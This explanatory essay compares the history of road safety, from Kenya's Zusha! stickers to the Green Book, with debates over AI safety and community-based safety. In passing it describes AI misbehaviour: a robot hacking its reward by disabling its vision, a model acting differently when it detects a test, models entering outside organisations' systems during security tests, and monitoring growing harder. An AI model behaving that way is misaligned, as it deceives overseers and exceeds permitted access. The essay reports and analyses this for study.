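A trial of the Zusha! stickers began in Nigeria in November 2022 with a bus company's fleet of nearly 3,000 vehicles, according to The Life You Can Save's *Our Decision to No Longer Feature Zusha! On Our Best Charities List*. The charity still thought the stickers could be highly effective, but it withdrew its recommendation because it knew too little about the programme's future. It mentioned "valuable insight" from the trials in Uganda and Tanzania but did not say whether accidents had fallen.

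### Whose campaign it was

Vic Langenhoff and Candy Lightner each started a campaign after losing a daughter to the danger they were fighting. The Kenyan campaign came from people who did not depend on matatus. Two professors in Washington designed it, and a think tank, a telephone company's foundation and later USAID paid for it. Passengers helped to choose the stickers, and cooperatives could refuse them, as three did. But passengers did not choose speaking up as the remedy, and they might have preferred better pay for drivers or fewer police roadblocks.

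The complaints that the stickers encouraged were still bottom-up. Passengers needed nobody's permission to complain, and in 2008 neither the government nor the police knew about the trial. Passengers could also hold the driver accountable in a small way, by demanding an explanation and making the rest of his trip unpleasant, but the owner, whose pay arrangements rewarded speeding, was not on board to hear them.

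Outside support was probably necessary to keep the campaign going. Seven years after the first trial, Habyarimana and Jack found no lasting effect from its stickers. They compared road accidents to a chronic condition that needs continuing treatment, and began changing the designs every six months so that people would keep noticing them. The campaign would not have needed new stickers if passengers had formed a lasting habit of speaking up.

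By then the campaign was well established across Kenya. gui2de's *Zusha!*, the researchers' own account, describes the campaign's launch in May 2015 with Kenya's transport authority, insurance companies and vehicle owners. The *Give Well Report* counts 51,276 vehicles that had received stickers and lists General Motors among the supporters. But when staff checked about 21,000 vehicles at bus parks in 2017, about 22 per cent had the full set on display. Some drivers and insurance agents apparently kept the stickers in their envelope until they heard that they had won the lottery. Inspectors at the government's inspection centres were supposed to put up the stickers if the driver had not.

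## AI safety borrows from the car, and its critics answer, 2016–2026

Kenya's sticker campaign tried to make journeys safer in vehicles that other people had designed. AI safety researchers mostly started with the design. An early and much-cited statement of their aims was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), by six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They defined an accident as a case in which a designer had a task in mind, but the system built for it "produced harmful and unexpected results". They then sorted accidents by what had gone wrong in the design, using an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

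- Side effects. The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking. Its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- Oversight. It cannot ask the staff about every object on the floor, so it has to work out for itself that a sweet wrapper is rubbish and a phone is not.
- Exploration. While trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
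- Changed surroundings. It learned to clean in an office, and some of its habits are dangerous in a factory.

Protecting the vase is harder than it looks. An engineer could deduct points for breaking vases, but nobody can list everything in a building that a robot might damage. She could penalise change in general instead:

score = reward for the task − penalty × d(s_i, s_0)

Here s_0 is the state of the room at the start, s_i is its state now, and d is the distance between them. This robot would spare the vase, but it would also try to stop people from moving the chairs, because that changes the room. The engineer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still. But standing still can be dangerous, for instance if the robot is carrying a heavy box. She could not get this formula from a law or a safety culture, which is a good reason to treat part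 of AI safety as technical research.

Amodei and colleagues strongly supported work on privacy, fairness and security but treated these as separate from accidents. Like Nader, they traced harm to the designer's choices. But by their definition, a system that does exactly what its designer expected cannot cause an accident, even if it hurts many people.

### What the car was meant to justify

People who wanted rules for AI borrowed from car safety, usually one device or institution at a time. Elon Musk used seat belts to argue for regulating early. On Joe Rogan's podcast in 2018, he said that the car industry had fought seat-belt rules for years despite obvious evidence for belts, and that regulation that slow would come too late for AI. But he thought AI was the greater danger, and had told American state governors a year earlier that it threatened civilisation in a way that car accidents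 did not.

In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a federal agency called the National Algorithms Safety Board. He modelled it on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, including some car crashes. The NTSB can question companies and publish its judgement, but it cannot order them to change anything. It resembles Bovens's ombudsman in this respect.

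In May 2023 Microsoft proposed that the law require "safety brakes" in AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as the electricity grid. It compared them with the brakes on school buses, lifts and high-speed trains. The comparison supports a narrow rule that operators must be able to slow or stop such systems, but it has little bearing on a chatbot or a hospital's risk score.

That same month Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the development of the most capable models and could withdraw the licence. This only loosely resembles a driving licence, which the state gives to the driver. It also differs from the rules for American carmakers, who certify their own cars.

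By July 2023, Dario Amodei had left Google and co-founded the AI company Anthropic. He told senators that month that future models would be like cars or aeroplanes, very useful but lethal if badly designed or misused, and that they should therefore have to pass safety tests before release. Such a rule would go further than American car law and be closer to how governments certify aircraft.

His sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, used crash tests differently in December 2025, comparing the company's reports on its models' faults with a carmaker's crash-test footage. Such footage may alarm buyers at first but can win them over once they learn that the company fixed the problem. The comparison is an argument for voluntary disclosure, and it assumes that customers will reward safety. Road history only partly supports that assumption, because American carmakers improved protection for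 occupants while pedestrian deaths rose. AI customers may likewise pay to avoid errors that hurt them and care less about errors that hurt others.

All these comparisons are about what a manufacturer should build or what the state should require, and none gives a role to the people in the road.

### Accidents that the design did not explain

In a paper first circulated in 2020, Raji and Dobbe took three of the five problems from 2016 and looked for a real case of each. Their case for exploration was the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The software had failed to identify her as a pedestrian. Uber was still developing the car and expected it to make mistakes, so an operator sat at the wheel, but the operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review operators' behavior but "rarely did so", and the NTSB blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

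Raji and Dobbe use Netflix as their example of a side effect. The company released customers' viewing records for a contest to improve its recommendations, then cancelled a second contest after subscribers sued over their privacy. Better control of the algorithm would not have helped, because the harm came from something the company wanted. American law protects video records unusually well, and they doubt that Netflix would have cancelled the second contest without that protection.

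Raji and Dobbe's example of an oversight problem is an IBM Watson tool for advising on cancer treatment. A Texas hospital spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy law kept the developers from seeing patients' records, so they trained the tool on guidelines and journals, and its advice was often too general to use. Raji and Dobbe say it also could not adapt when a new drug changed lung-cancer treatment on evidence from only four lung-cancer patients. They give this as a reason the project closed, but they date the drug to 2018 and cite a 2017 article for the closure.

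Three chosen cases can show that the 2016 vocabulary misses some causes, but not how often. The Uber crash also had a technical cause, since software that recognised the woman might have saved her even with a distracted operator. An attentive operator might have saved her too. The case therefore supports fixing both problems more strongly than it supports shifting attention away from the software.

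Dobbe went on to offer a method. In systems safety, an analyst treats whatever makes decisions as a controller, whether it is a person, a program or both together, and asks whether it meets four conditions. Dobbe applied them to the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal:

1. The controller needs a goal that includes safety limits. The Dutch system had no safeguard against wrongly accusing a family.
2. It must be able to affect the situation. This one could, because officials acted on its risk scores.
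3. It must be able to observe the situation properly. The Dutch system relied on illegitimate inputs.
4. It needs a model of what its actions do. Nothing in the system represented what a false accusation does to a household.

An analyst who had included the families' finances and health in the analysis would have had reason to demand a proper way to appeal. The method's main advantage over testing the model's accuracy is that it lists the missing appeal alongside the bad data, so engineers and lawyers cannot each assume the other will deal with it.

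### Who decides what AI safety is about

By 2023, governments were funding AI safety. Britain had just committed £100 million to a taskforce on large AI models and was planning an international summit. In a Science editorial, *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) warned that the technical agenda was inadequate. They noted that big AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They argued that, without checks, companies use advanced technology to pursue power and profit at the expense of human rights and democracy, so AI safety must include protecting both.

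In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues examined where the technical agenda came from. They described AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Many of its ideas come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and from longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. They also studied how the community sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. Funding helped spread these ideas, especially in 2022, when a fund linked to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX gave grants to many of the community's projects. FTX collapsed later that year, but the community kept growing.

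Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports similar concerns from people in or close to the field. Coefficient Giving, a funder with roots in effective altruism, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI, and it is also Transformer's main funder. Researchers often publish on their own forums because peer review is slow. A former OpenAI employee described how policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications.

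This funding gives outsiders a reason to check the community's work, and makes it more likely that whole subjects go unstudied because no funder cares about them. It doesn't show that the community is wrong about AI, because a belief can be true whoever pays for research on it. The same applies to the critics, who have institutes and funders of their own.

### Nader and the lessons of past disasters

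Dobbe returned to the argument in February 2025, days after the International AI Safety Report came out. The report had acknowledged that even the best technical safeguards have "highly significant limitations". Dobbe replied that this was predictable, because safety depends on where and how people use a model, and the developer of a general-purpose model cannot know all its uses in advance. He also objected to the phrase "unintended harms", arguing that once developers know a model sometimes fails in a certain way, such failures are foreseeable and developers should not leave users to catch them. He called "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron and suggested that people doing safety-critical work often use simpler models instead.

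This advice is sensible for a hospital or an air-traffic control centre, but it goes too far as a general claim because some features are dangerous almost everywhere. The rigid steering columns of the 1950s could kill all kinds of drivers on all kinds of roads, and a model that helps anyone make a biological weapon on request would be unsafe in nearly any setting.

Kroll and colleagues take their title from Nader's book and apply his argument to AI. As they read him, Nader spread responsibility for crashes across society, whereas AI companies still tend to look for faults that they can isolate and fix. They list six lessons from past disasters that they believe the AI industry has not learned:

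| What goes wrong | An earlier case | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations underestimate risk | The Challenger space shuttle | Treating test scores as proof of safety |
| Incentives favour growth | Boeing's 737 MAX | Safety reviewers cannot veto a release |
| Everyone is always in a hurry | The submarine USS Scorpion, lost after the navy cut short its overhaul | Companies race one another and ship unfinished products |
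| Nobody wants bad news | Silicon Valley Bank, which changed its risk model after a worrying stress test | Companies sideline research on harm |
| Sound parts combine badly | Chernobyl | Relying on filters added to a model |
| The operator takes the blame | The Uber crash in Tempe | A "human in the loop" has to catch the model's errors |

The last row comes closest to the history of the road, in which motordom shifted blame onto pedestrians by popularising the word "jaywalker". The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, as the front of a car absorbs a collision. Prosecutors charged the Uber operator with negligent homicide. Kroll and colleagues expect something similar in hospitals, where a chatbot may recommend the wrong medicine and the nurse who was supposed to check it takes the blame.

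Kroll and colleagues' use of Nader is only half right. Nader widened responsibility, but the law that followed worked largely by setting standards for parts of the car that a laboratory could test, and those standards probably saved hundreds of thousands of lives. Kroll and colleagues seem to recognise this when they remark in passing that seat belts would help too. Nader's success is therefore evidence for component standards as well as for looking beyond components.

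They could reply that the tests differ. Engineers know how a steering column injures a chest, so they can infer something about injuries from a limit on how far the column moves in a crash. The link between a model's score on a set of questions and the harm it will do in a hospital or a benefits office is usually not so well understood. This objection to AI safety tests is stronger than the comparison with Nader because it explains why a method that worked for cars may not work for AI.

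The list of disasters also leaves out the many organisations that rush, reward growth and dislike bad news without causing a catastrophe. It can therefore show how these habits contributed in each case, but not how much they raise the risk.

### How the word "safety" has widened

Part of the disagreement is about what "safe" means. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) borrowed an idea from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that concepts of harm such as "bullying" and "trauma" tend to expand. They took a common definition from safety science, in which a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment, and compared it with how governments, institutes and researchers talk about safe AI.

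They found that the meaning of "safety" had expanded in two directions. It now covers new kinds of harm, including systemic injustice and human extinction, and also milder harm, as when researchers count a chatbot's effect on users' mood as a safety problem. *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (Chen, 2023) quotes the US vice-president Kamala Harris using the word broadly, to include threats to individuals, communities and institutions as well as to humanity. According to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, even restrictions on advanced computer chips become a safety issue when people describe AI as a contest with China.

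Fearnley and Habli do not say whether broadening the meaning of "safety" is good overall. It lets people take neglected harms seriously and may push developers to state which harms they have considered. But a word that covers every bad outcome is little use to an inspector. They quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who asks readers to imagine the American workplace-safety agency also having to prevent discrimination and help people who lose their jobs. Companies can also exploit the vagueness by presenting ordinary model improvements as progress on safety.

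The study collects examples of each meaning, so it shows that the broad meanings exist but not how common they are. Under its baseline definition, a hotel that turned away a Black motorist made her unsafe only if she then came to physical harm, a view that readers of the Green Book would probably have rejected.

*What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) examined how AI companies use the word "safety". The researchers chose OpenAI, Google and Anthropic because their chatbots are widely used, and searched each company's website for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability". They collected the top 25 results for each company, 75 documents in all. Two of the researchers read samples separately and compared notes to develop a list of themes, which one of them then applied to the whole set. The team looked at what the documents covered and how their wording gave the companies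 authority.

The companies spread responsibility across themselves, users, governments and civil society. They promised tests, committees and continual improvement, but were much vaguer about who would face consequences after a particular harm. Google advised governments to be cautious about making anyone liable for AI systems, and Anthropic wanted regulation to be "as surgical as possible". In Bovens's terms, the documents describe many duties but rarely a forum that could impose consequences. Google did concede that leaving some of the most far-reaching decisions to companies would be undemocratic.

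De and colleagues quote comparisons with nuclear power, aviation, genetic engineering and space exploration, but none with cars. In nuclear power and aviation, trained specialists run the equipment and the public is mostly not involved. A comparison with driving would include millions of amateur drivers and the people they might hit.

The analysis covers public statements from three companies, collected by July 2025, and depends on the researchers' interpretation. It cannot show how the companies behave, or whether a court would hold them liable regardless of what their websites say.

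### Dangers that need technical work

Many AI safety researchers think the sociotechnical critics underestimate what is new about AI. Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, wrote in 2020 that if AI systems do not want to obey people, humanity could become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Kroll and colleagues reject this framing because they think speculation about future machines distracts from how harm arises in real organisations.

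Dobbe's four conditions suggest a reply that does not depend on speculation about superintelligence. A controller must be able to observe the system and must have a reasonably accurate model of it. If an AI model behaves well when it detects a test and differently at other times, even a company with a patient board, brave critics and a generous appeals procedure would be relying on false information. Finding out what the model is doing would take technical research, for example into its internal workings. Systems safety therefore needs this research, even if its proponents are right that the research cannot establish safety by itself.

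The car comparison is weakest here. A car does not change its behaviour of its own accord because it is being crash-tested, although some manufacturers have programmed cars to cheat in emissions tests. Korzekwa's objection to treating advanced AI as an ordinary product is strongest for systems that can plan and act with little supervision.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) disagree with both camps about the boundaries of the field. They define AI safety as any work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, so it is neither limited to catastrophes nor just a branch of safety engineering. This definition lets people work on a harm without first winning an argument about whether it belongs to the field, but funders and regulators still face the hard question of which harms to deal with first.

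### Looking for common ground

Some researchers have tried to get the two sides to work together. In November 2023 Lazar helped organise a Stanford workshop that brought AI safety researchers together with people who study fairness, accountability and ethics (Stanford HAI, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, 2024). In *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, Curtis, Iyer and colleagues (2025) acknowledge past conflict between the groups but find a large overlap in the outcomes they want. Their co-authors include Victoria Krakovna and David Krueger, both known for work on the risks of advanced AI.

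Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued in *AI safety for everyone* (2025) that the focus on human extinction had overshadowed decades of engineering work to make AI systems robust and reliable. This suggests some common ground between the camps, because a researcher can improve a system's reliability without taking a position on extinction.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh tested the idea of common ground on a larger scale in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), using the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers. The 1,770 ethics papers came from the field's two main conferences. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they took 1,780 papers from an earlier review and from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. They used software to compare the vocabulary of the two sets, and one of them then labelled each paper with up to three risks and up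 to three remedies.

The ethics papers were mostly about discrimination and other harms to people, and the safety papers were mostly about faults and dangerous capabilities in AI systems. Researchers in both fields studied some of the same problems, including AI decisions that nobody can explain, misleading tests and weak governance, but often for different reasons. An ethics researcher may want an explanation so that a rejected loan applicant can contest the decision, while a safety researcher may want one to monitor and control the model.

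The gap also seems to be narrowing. The software turned each abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were. The two groups of abstracts grew more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers became more like ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may explain some of the recent increase in similarity by making all abstracts sound alike. Leaving out blog posts also affects their result, since much of the discussion about AI safety takes place there.

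The ethics papers' distinctive vocabulary for remedies included "participatory" methods, which involve affected people in designing or judging a system. Convergence on tests and explanations could therefore continue without giving the public a larger role in AI safety.

### Who does the analysis

Systems safety is also a method for experts, so it does not by itself give the public that role. An analyst decides which losses count, where the system ends and which conditions are hazards. Dobbe's example is software that predicts where crime will happen. A careful analyst would include the habits of the police, because officers who already make too many arrests in one district will produce data that leads the software to send them back there. The district's residents may supply useful information, but the method gives them no way to refuse the software.

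Dobbe wants people exposed to a hazard to have a voice in controlling it, and Raji and Dobbe call for "meaningful forms of dissent across affected communities". Kroll and colleagues explain that, besides an invitation to speak, critics need independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. If they lack these, an organisation can appoint an official dissenter and carry on as before. The engineers who warned against launching Challenger in the cold worked on the programme and understood its rockets, but the launch went ahead. A Dutch parent with a wrong fraud score had neither that kind of knowledge nor a place in the organisation that ran the system.

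## The 2025 proposal: AI safety as a lived practice

A Dutch parent with a wrong fraud score could not have audited the software, but she knew what a false accusation does to a household. Becerra Sandoval and Jing argue that people in her position know things that AI safety needs. They presented their paper in June 2025 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Becerra Sandoval trained as a historian of science and technology, according to Harvard's Department of the History of Science, and the argument starts from history. It runs roughly like this:

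1. Writers on AI safety use the history of the road to show why certain measures matter, above all safe design and regulation.
2. They take their examples from road rules, seat belts and car law, and these have come to dominate how the field thinks about safety.
3. The same history includes people who made travel safer from the ground up, as the Pan-American Highway, the Green Book and the Virgen del Carmen illustrate.
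4. Safety is therefore "a felt and lived practice". It relates to social, cultural, economic and political conditions as well as to the features of a system.
5. Design and regulation sometimes turn out to be insufficient.
6. When that happens, the people living with the danger hold the knowledge needed to think up suitable community tools and practices.
7. This raises questions for AI safety research about who counts as an expert and who is able to act.

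Becerra Sandoval and Jing call their claim about lived practice a "provocation", so they may have meant it mainly to start a debate.

### What the usual comparison leaves out

Some car comparisons do consider people. *Beyond "Hallucinations"* (2025), a paper on how people reason with language models, likens the growth of these models to a race for horsepower. In its account, cars became viable for society once they had mirrors, seat belts and crumple zones, but even the best machine is dangerous without a skilled driver. "Don't blindly trust AI" therefore becomes the new "Don't drink and drive". This comparison treats people as operators who need better habits and does not consider what drivers have noticed about the car. It also leaves out people who never chose to use the machine, such as pedestrians, or patients scored by a hospital's model.

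Road-safety researchers May, Tranter and Warn see a similar gap in their own field. They argue that Australian programmes accept the "culture of speed" and so favour technical and physical fixes for its symptoms. They want more focus on community schemes that change how people travel.

For AI safety research, the gap can be roughly counted. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten major conferences between 2020 and 2025. They ended up with 2,182 papers on AI safety and 4,226 on AI ethics, and recorded which methods and evidence each paper used:

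| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Systems in actual use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

About 11 per cent of the safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics papers. None of the safety papers named Black communities. Silva and Oduro identify Becerra Sandoval and Jing's paper as the only work focused on race that both framed its argument as safety and named Black communities. It appeared at an ethics conference.

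Part of this difference comes from how Silva and Oduro defined safety. They counted a paper as safety only if it was about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, which put most work on discrimination under ethics. They acknowledge this, and chose the definition because it matches the one in the big developers' safety policies. Papers about the inner workings of a model may also not need interviews. Even among the ethics papers, only about one in ten studied people, so AI safety is not the only field that neglects lived experience.

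The three historical cases show that travellers protected one another in ways no engineer had designed, but it is harder to say how well this worked. Only the Green Book case comes close to showing the clear connection between practice and safety that Bartha's standard for analogies requires.

### Two readings of the claim

On a modest reading, community practice supplements design and law. Seat belts and crash tests stay, and the people exposed to the risks they miss help to deal with those risks. On a strong reading, safety is not a measurable fact, so neither crash rates nor test scores can establish who is safe.

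The wording mostly supports the modest reading. Becerra Sandoval and Jing write that safety is "more than a measurable, objective fact", which most naturally means that it is such a fact and also something else. They connect safety to social conditions as well as the system's features. They also turn to community knowledge when system-based measures are not enough, which presupposes that those measures are sometimes enough.

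They describe community-based safety as a "different paradigm", which sounds more like a replacement than a supplement. They also credit people living with the danger with all the knowledge needed, but only for devising community tools. Green's readers and the postal workers knew enough to compile a hotel guide. They did not need to know how to draft the Civil Rights Act to do so, though the guide could not substitute for the Act.

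### What official safety measures miss

If the modest reading is right, there should be some dangers that designers and regulators miss but the people exposed to them notice. Official safety measures can even create such dangers. Police enforcement is one of the oldest tools of American road safety, but it can endanger drivers in ways that no crash test would reveal. Kajeepeta (2024), in *A Community-Centered Public Health Approach to Traffic Safety*, quotes a Black man whose father taught him how to survive a police stop. His father told him to make no sudden moves, keep his hands on the steering wheel, have his licence and insurance card within reach, and answer respectfully.

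Something similar has happened with AI. Developers use filters to catch toxic or hateful language, and they train models to avoid it. Silva and Oduro cite studies from several conferences that found these measures harmed some of the people they might have protected, especially speakers of African American English. A writer may notice at once when a filter deletes her harmless sentence as abuse, but she cannot tell whether her dialect was the reason without comparing many sentences. Researchers can use experiences like hers to decide what to study, then measure how widespread the problem is.

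Averages easily hide differences of this kind. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in self-driving car safety, notes that deaths per mile vary by a factor of 3.4 between American states, and adds that the risk also depends on who the potential victim is (Koopman 2024). The national rate is accurate but a poor guide for someone who walks to work in the most dangerous state.

A bolder version of the claim is that affected people tend to notice harm before anyone else. In an essay for Just Tech, the founder of Measure, a group that works on community-led evaluation, writes that this has been the pattern over a decade of work in schools, healthcare and public safety. This testimony is useful, but a group like Measure mostly meets communities that have noticed a problem and is unlikely to hear from people who were harmed without knowing it.

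The modest reading is therefore correct for some dangers, and probably for many. The number is unknown because hardly anyone has compared what affected people report with what audits and tests find in the same system.

### Whether safety is a measurable fact

The strong reading has defenders outside AI. Writing about policing in the United States in *When safety for you means danger for me*, Rabelo, Stewart and colleagues describe public safety as a political project, "not an objective or static reality". One of their examples is about which harms receive attention. In 2021 a video of a man stealing less than $1,000 of goods from a Walgreens shop appeared on all the major news outlets, and he later went to prison. Less than a year earlier, the company had agreed to pay $4.5 million to settle a lawsuit accusing it of underpaying staff for seven years, but only one major outlet covered the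 settlement.

Rabelo and colleagues are right that counting involves choices. Somebody chose to include shoplifting in the crime figures but not unpaid wages, and NHTSA chose to count only people inside cars for its 56 per cent figure. How much risk is acceptable is also a value judgement, which people cannot settle by measurement. But once people have agreed on what to count, a count can be right or wrong, because whether a car hit a pedestrian does not depend on how anybody feels about it.

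Becerra Sandoval and Jing's own argument depends on facts about who is in danger. They contrast the "sense of safety" of privileged groups with "actual safety", and they cite evidence that people with mental illness are far more likely to suffer violence than to commit it. If safety could not be measured at all, they would lose their best answer to someone who feels threatened by a mentally ill neighbour. They would have the same difficulty with the Green Book, because the hotel owners and the motorists they turned away felt very differently about segregation, and it matters that the motorists were in more danger.

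Researchers can measure social conditions too. According to UT Austin's *Unyielding Bias*, a team recorded more than 1,000 hours of video at two junctions in Austin, Texas, to find out whether drivers yield to some people more than others. The recordings contain over 20,000 crossings, including more than 3,000 in which a driver and a pedestrian had to respond to each other. Footage like this could confirm or count against a woman's claim that cars do not stop for people like her.

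The part of the strong reading that holds up is its warning about how people use numbers. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) argues that model cards, short documents that summarise what a model is for and how it performed on tests, can push lived experience aside by making measurement look like the proper way to do AI ethics. The paper's remedy is "humble technical practices", meaning measurements that make their limits clear. A rating for automatic brakes could state that the tests took place in daylight. That would cost the manufacturer almost nothing and would help anyone who walks on an unlit road.

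### One group's safety and another's danger

How safe people feel can differ from how safe they are. Koopman hypothesizes that people will judge each crash of a robotaxi (a driverless taxi) by asking whether they would have avoided it themselves. If he is right, robotaxis could crash less often than human drivers and still seem more dangerous, because they make some mistakes that no person would.

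The best defence of felt safety is that it matters in its own right and affects what people do. A family that keeps its children indoors because the street seems dangerous has lost something, whatever the crash figures are. The feeling may also reflect a real hazard that nobody has recorded yet. These are good reasons to ask people how safe they feel, but not to replace the crash figures with their answers.

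More seriously, one group's sense of safety can endanger another. Rabelo and colleagues cite research showing that white Americans think a neighbourhood has more crime when more young Black men live there, even after controlling for the reported crime rate. The white residents of a sundown town may well have felt safer because they kept Black travellers out after dark.

*Building the Beloved Community* (Chordia, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) describes a present-day version. Apps such as Nextdoor and Citizen let neighbours share alerts about crime and other incidents. They can make users feel safer, but they also encourage people to watch and report one another, which harms racial minorities and homeless people most. These apps fit the definition of community-based safety quite well, since neighbours warn one another much as the Green Book's readers did. However, mistakes harm different people.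 A hotel could lose its free listing over a mistaken complaint to Green, whereas a mistaken alert can send the police after a stranger.

Supporters of community-based safety can reply that the community must include the people whom others fear. Chordia and colleagues studied one attempt to do this in an Atlanta neighbourhood of about 3,000 people, where residents could contact a social worker about incidents involving homeless people. After conducting 17 interviews and studying the local Facebook group, they proposed that designers aim to meet everyone's basic needs and build relationships that support accountability, instead of only protecting an app's users. The interviewees had all contacted the social worker, so the study is better evidence about them than about the homeless people involved. Interviews alone also cannot establish whether anyone was safer.

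Koopman's rule for self-driving cars is stricter. He says designers should avoid increasing the risk to any group, even if the total risk falls. Suppose a new technology cuts road deaths in a city from 100 a year to 50, while deaths among children rise from 10 to 20. His rule would reject the change because more children die. If designers applied the rule to every small group, it could block improvements that save many lives, so it probably works better as a reason to redesign than as an absolute veto. Community groups could adopt the rule too, but they would then have to count harm separately for each group of people, and nobody who held the strong reading could consistently ask them to do that.

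### Dangers that people cannot see

Lived knowledge requires someone to have experienced a harm and recognised it. A patient cannot report that a hospital's model failed to recommend extra care for her if she does not know that it did. Other hazards are visible but so rare that people learn almost nothing about them from personal experience.

Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes a 2016 paper that asked how many miles a self-driving car would have to cover before its record proved it safe. The basic calculation is short. If p is the chance of a death per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is about e^(−pn). To be 95 per cent confident that a car is no deadlier than the American average, a tester needs enough miles without a death that an average car would have had only a 5 per cent chance of matching the record:

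e^(−pn) = 0.05, so n ≈ 3 / p

At the 2025 rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, n is about 273 million miles, which would take a person who drives 13,000 miles a year about 21,000 years. Decades of driving without a fatal crash are therefore very weak evidence that a driver, or a car, is safer than average.

Drivers could pool their reports, since 21,000 of them together cover the same distance in a year. NHTSA does something like this when it searches owners' complaints for a pattern. But pooling turns lived experience into statistics, because somebody has to collect the reports and know how many miles the drivers covered.

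New hazards are even harder to deal with. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had entered outside organisations' real computer systems during security tests. Those organisations could hardly have foreseen this danger, and Anthropic had not anticipated it in its own testing either.

Laboratory measurement has weaknesses of its own. Anthropic says that building tests that represent how a system will behave in use is an open research problem. Monitoring the system in use may not make up for this. The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system seem to be weakening.

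Becerra Sandoval and Jing could fairly answer that they offer community knowledge for cases where system-based measures fall short, and never claim that it covers every hazard. But there are AI hazards that both the laboratory and the public may miss. For these, people outside the company mostly depend on it to search its own records and disclose what it finds, or on a regulator that can make it do so.

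### Who does the work of staying safe

The people in most danger usually have to do most of the work of avoiding it. De and colleagues call this "safety work", a term from criminology that includes what survivors of domestic violence do to escape a partner's control over their devices. The father's advice in Kajeepeta's report is safety work too, because his son had to change how he moved and spoke while the police did not have to change anything.

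Praise for local knowledge can make this arrangement sound fair, but making everyone responsible for a dangerous bend allows the roads authority to wait for residents to deal with it. The Victorian Government in Australia introduces a road-safety grant programme by saying that "road safety is everyone's responsibility" and that communities may be best placed to identify their own problems. Both statements are reasonable, and a grant at least pays for some of the work.

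AI companies also leave some of the safety work to their users. De and colleagues read Google's policy on how people may use its AI products as transferring part of the safety burden to them. Google also wants users to avoid trusting a system more than its accuracy warrants, which is good advice but hard to follow for someone who cannot check the answer. Kroll and colleagues go further and argue that many current approaches to AI safety end up "laundering responsibility" to front-line developers and the people who use the tools.

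The best reply to this objection is that people at risk already do this work, and ignoring it does not lighten their burden. Documenting it can also support demands that others act, as testimony about Black travellers did when it helped to defend the Civil Rights Act. Becerra Sandoval and Jing turn to community practice when system-based measures prove insufficient, so they are not excusing manufacturers from taking those measures. But a company might still treat community practice as a reason to leave its own measures insufficient.

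An AI system's maker can ignore warnings that circulate only among users, but it may have to act if they also reach a body that can demand a repair, as a driver's complaint to NHTSA does. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute proposes separating ownership of an AI system from participation in managing its risks, so that independent groups with relevant expertise can take part. The rules for participation would have to make clear that these groups do not take over the owner's liability.

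### How far AI resembles the road

Road safety and AI safety are most alike in who gets the blame. Supporters of self-driving cars often cite an NHTSA figure that drivers cause 94 per cent of crashes. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* points out that NHTSA described the driver's error as only the last event in a chain and warned against treating it as the cause. Bad lighting or poor road design may have come earlier. People who blame a user for trusting a chatbot's wrong answer are also looking only at the last event, and the user may be able to describe what led up to it.

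With AI, as on the roads, people also wait a long time for protection. Dobbe observes that effective safety standards for a new technology have often taken decades to mature. The Green Book was published for about 30 years, mostly before the law changed. People who use AI systems, or are judged by institutions that use them, will likewise need ways to cope in the meantime. AI develops much faster than cars did, so these methods may go out of date sooner, but rules may fall behind even more easily.

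The comparison weakens when people need to find one another. A motorist turned away from a hotel because she was Black knew that it would refuse other Black travellers, and she knew where to find them. Families with high fraud scores may live in different cities and not know what they have in common, or even that a score exists. Chatbot users can find one another more easily, because they can post an odd answer online and ask whether anyone else has had one like it.

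People also have to be able to act on a warning. Families who cannot switch to another tax office can still use a warning if they have a right to appeal, because they can cite a list of similar cases, which is better evidence than a single complaint.

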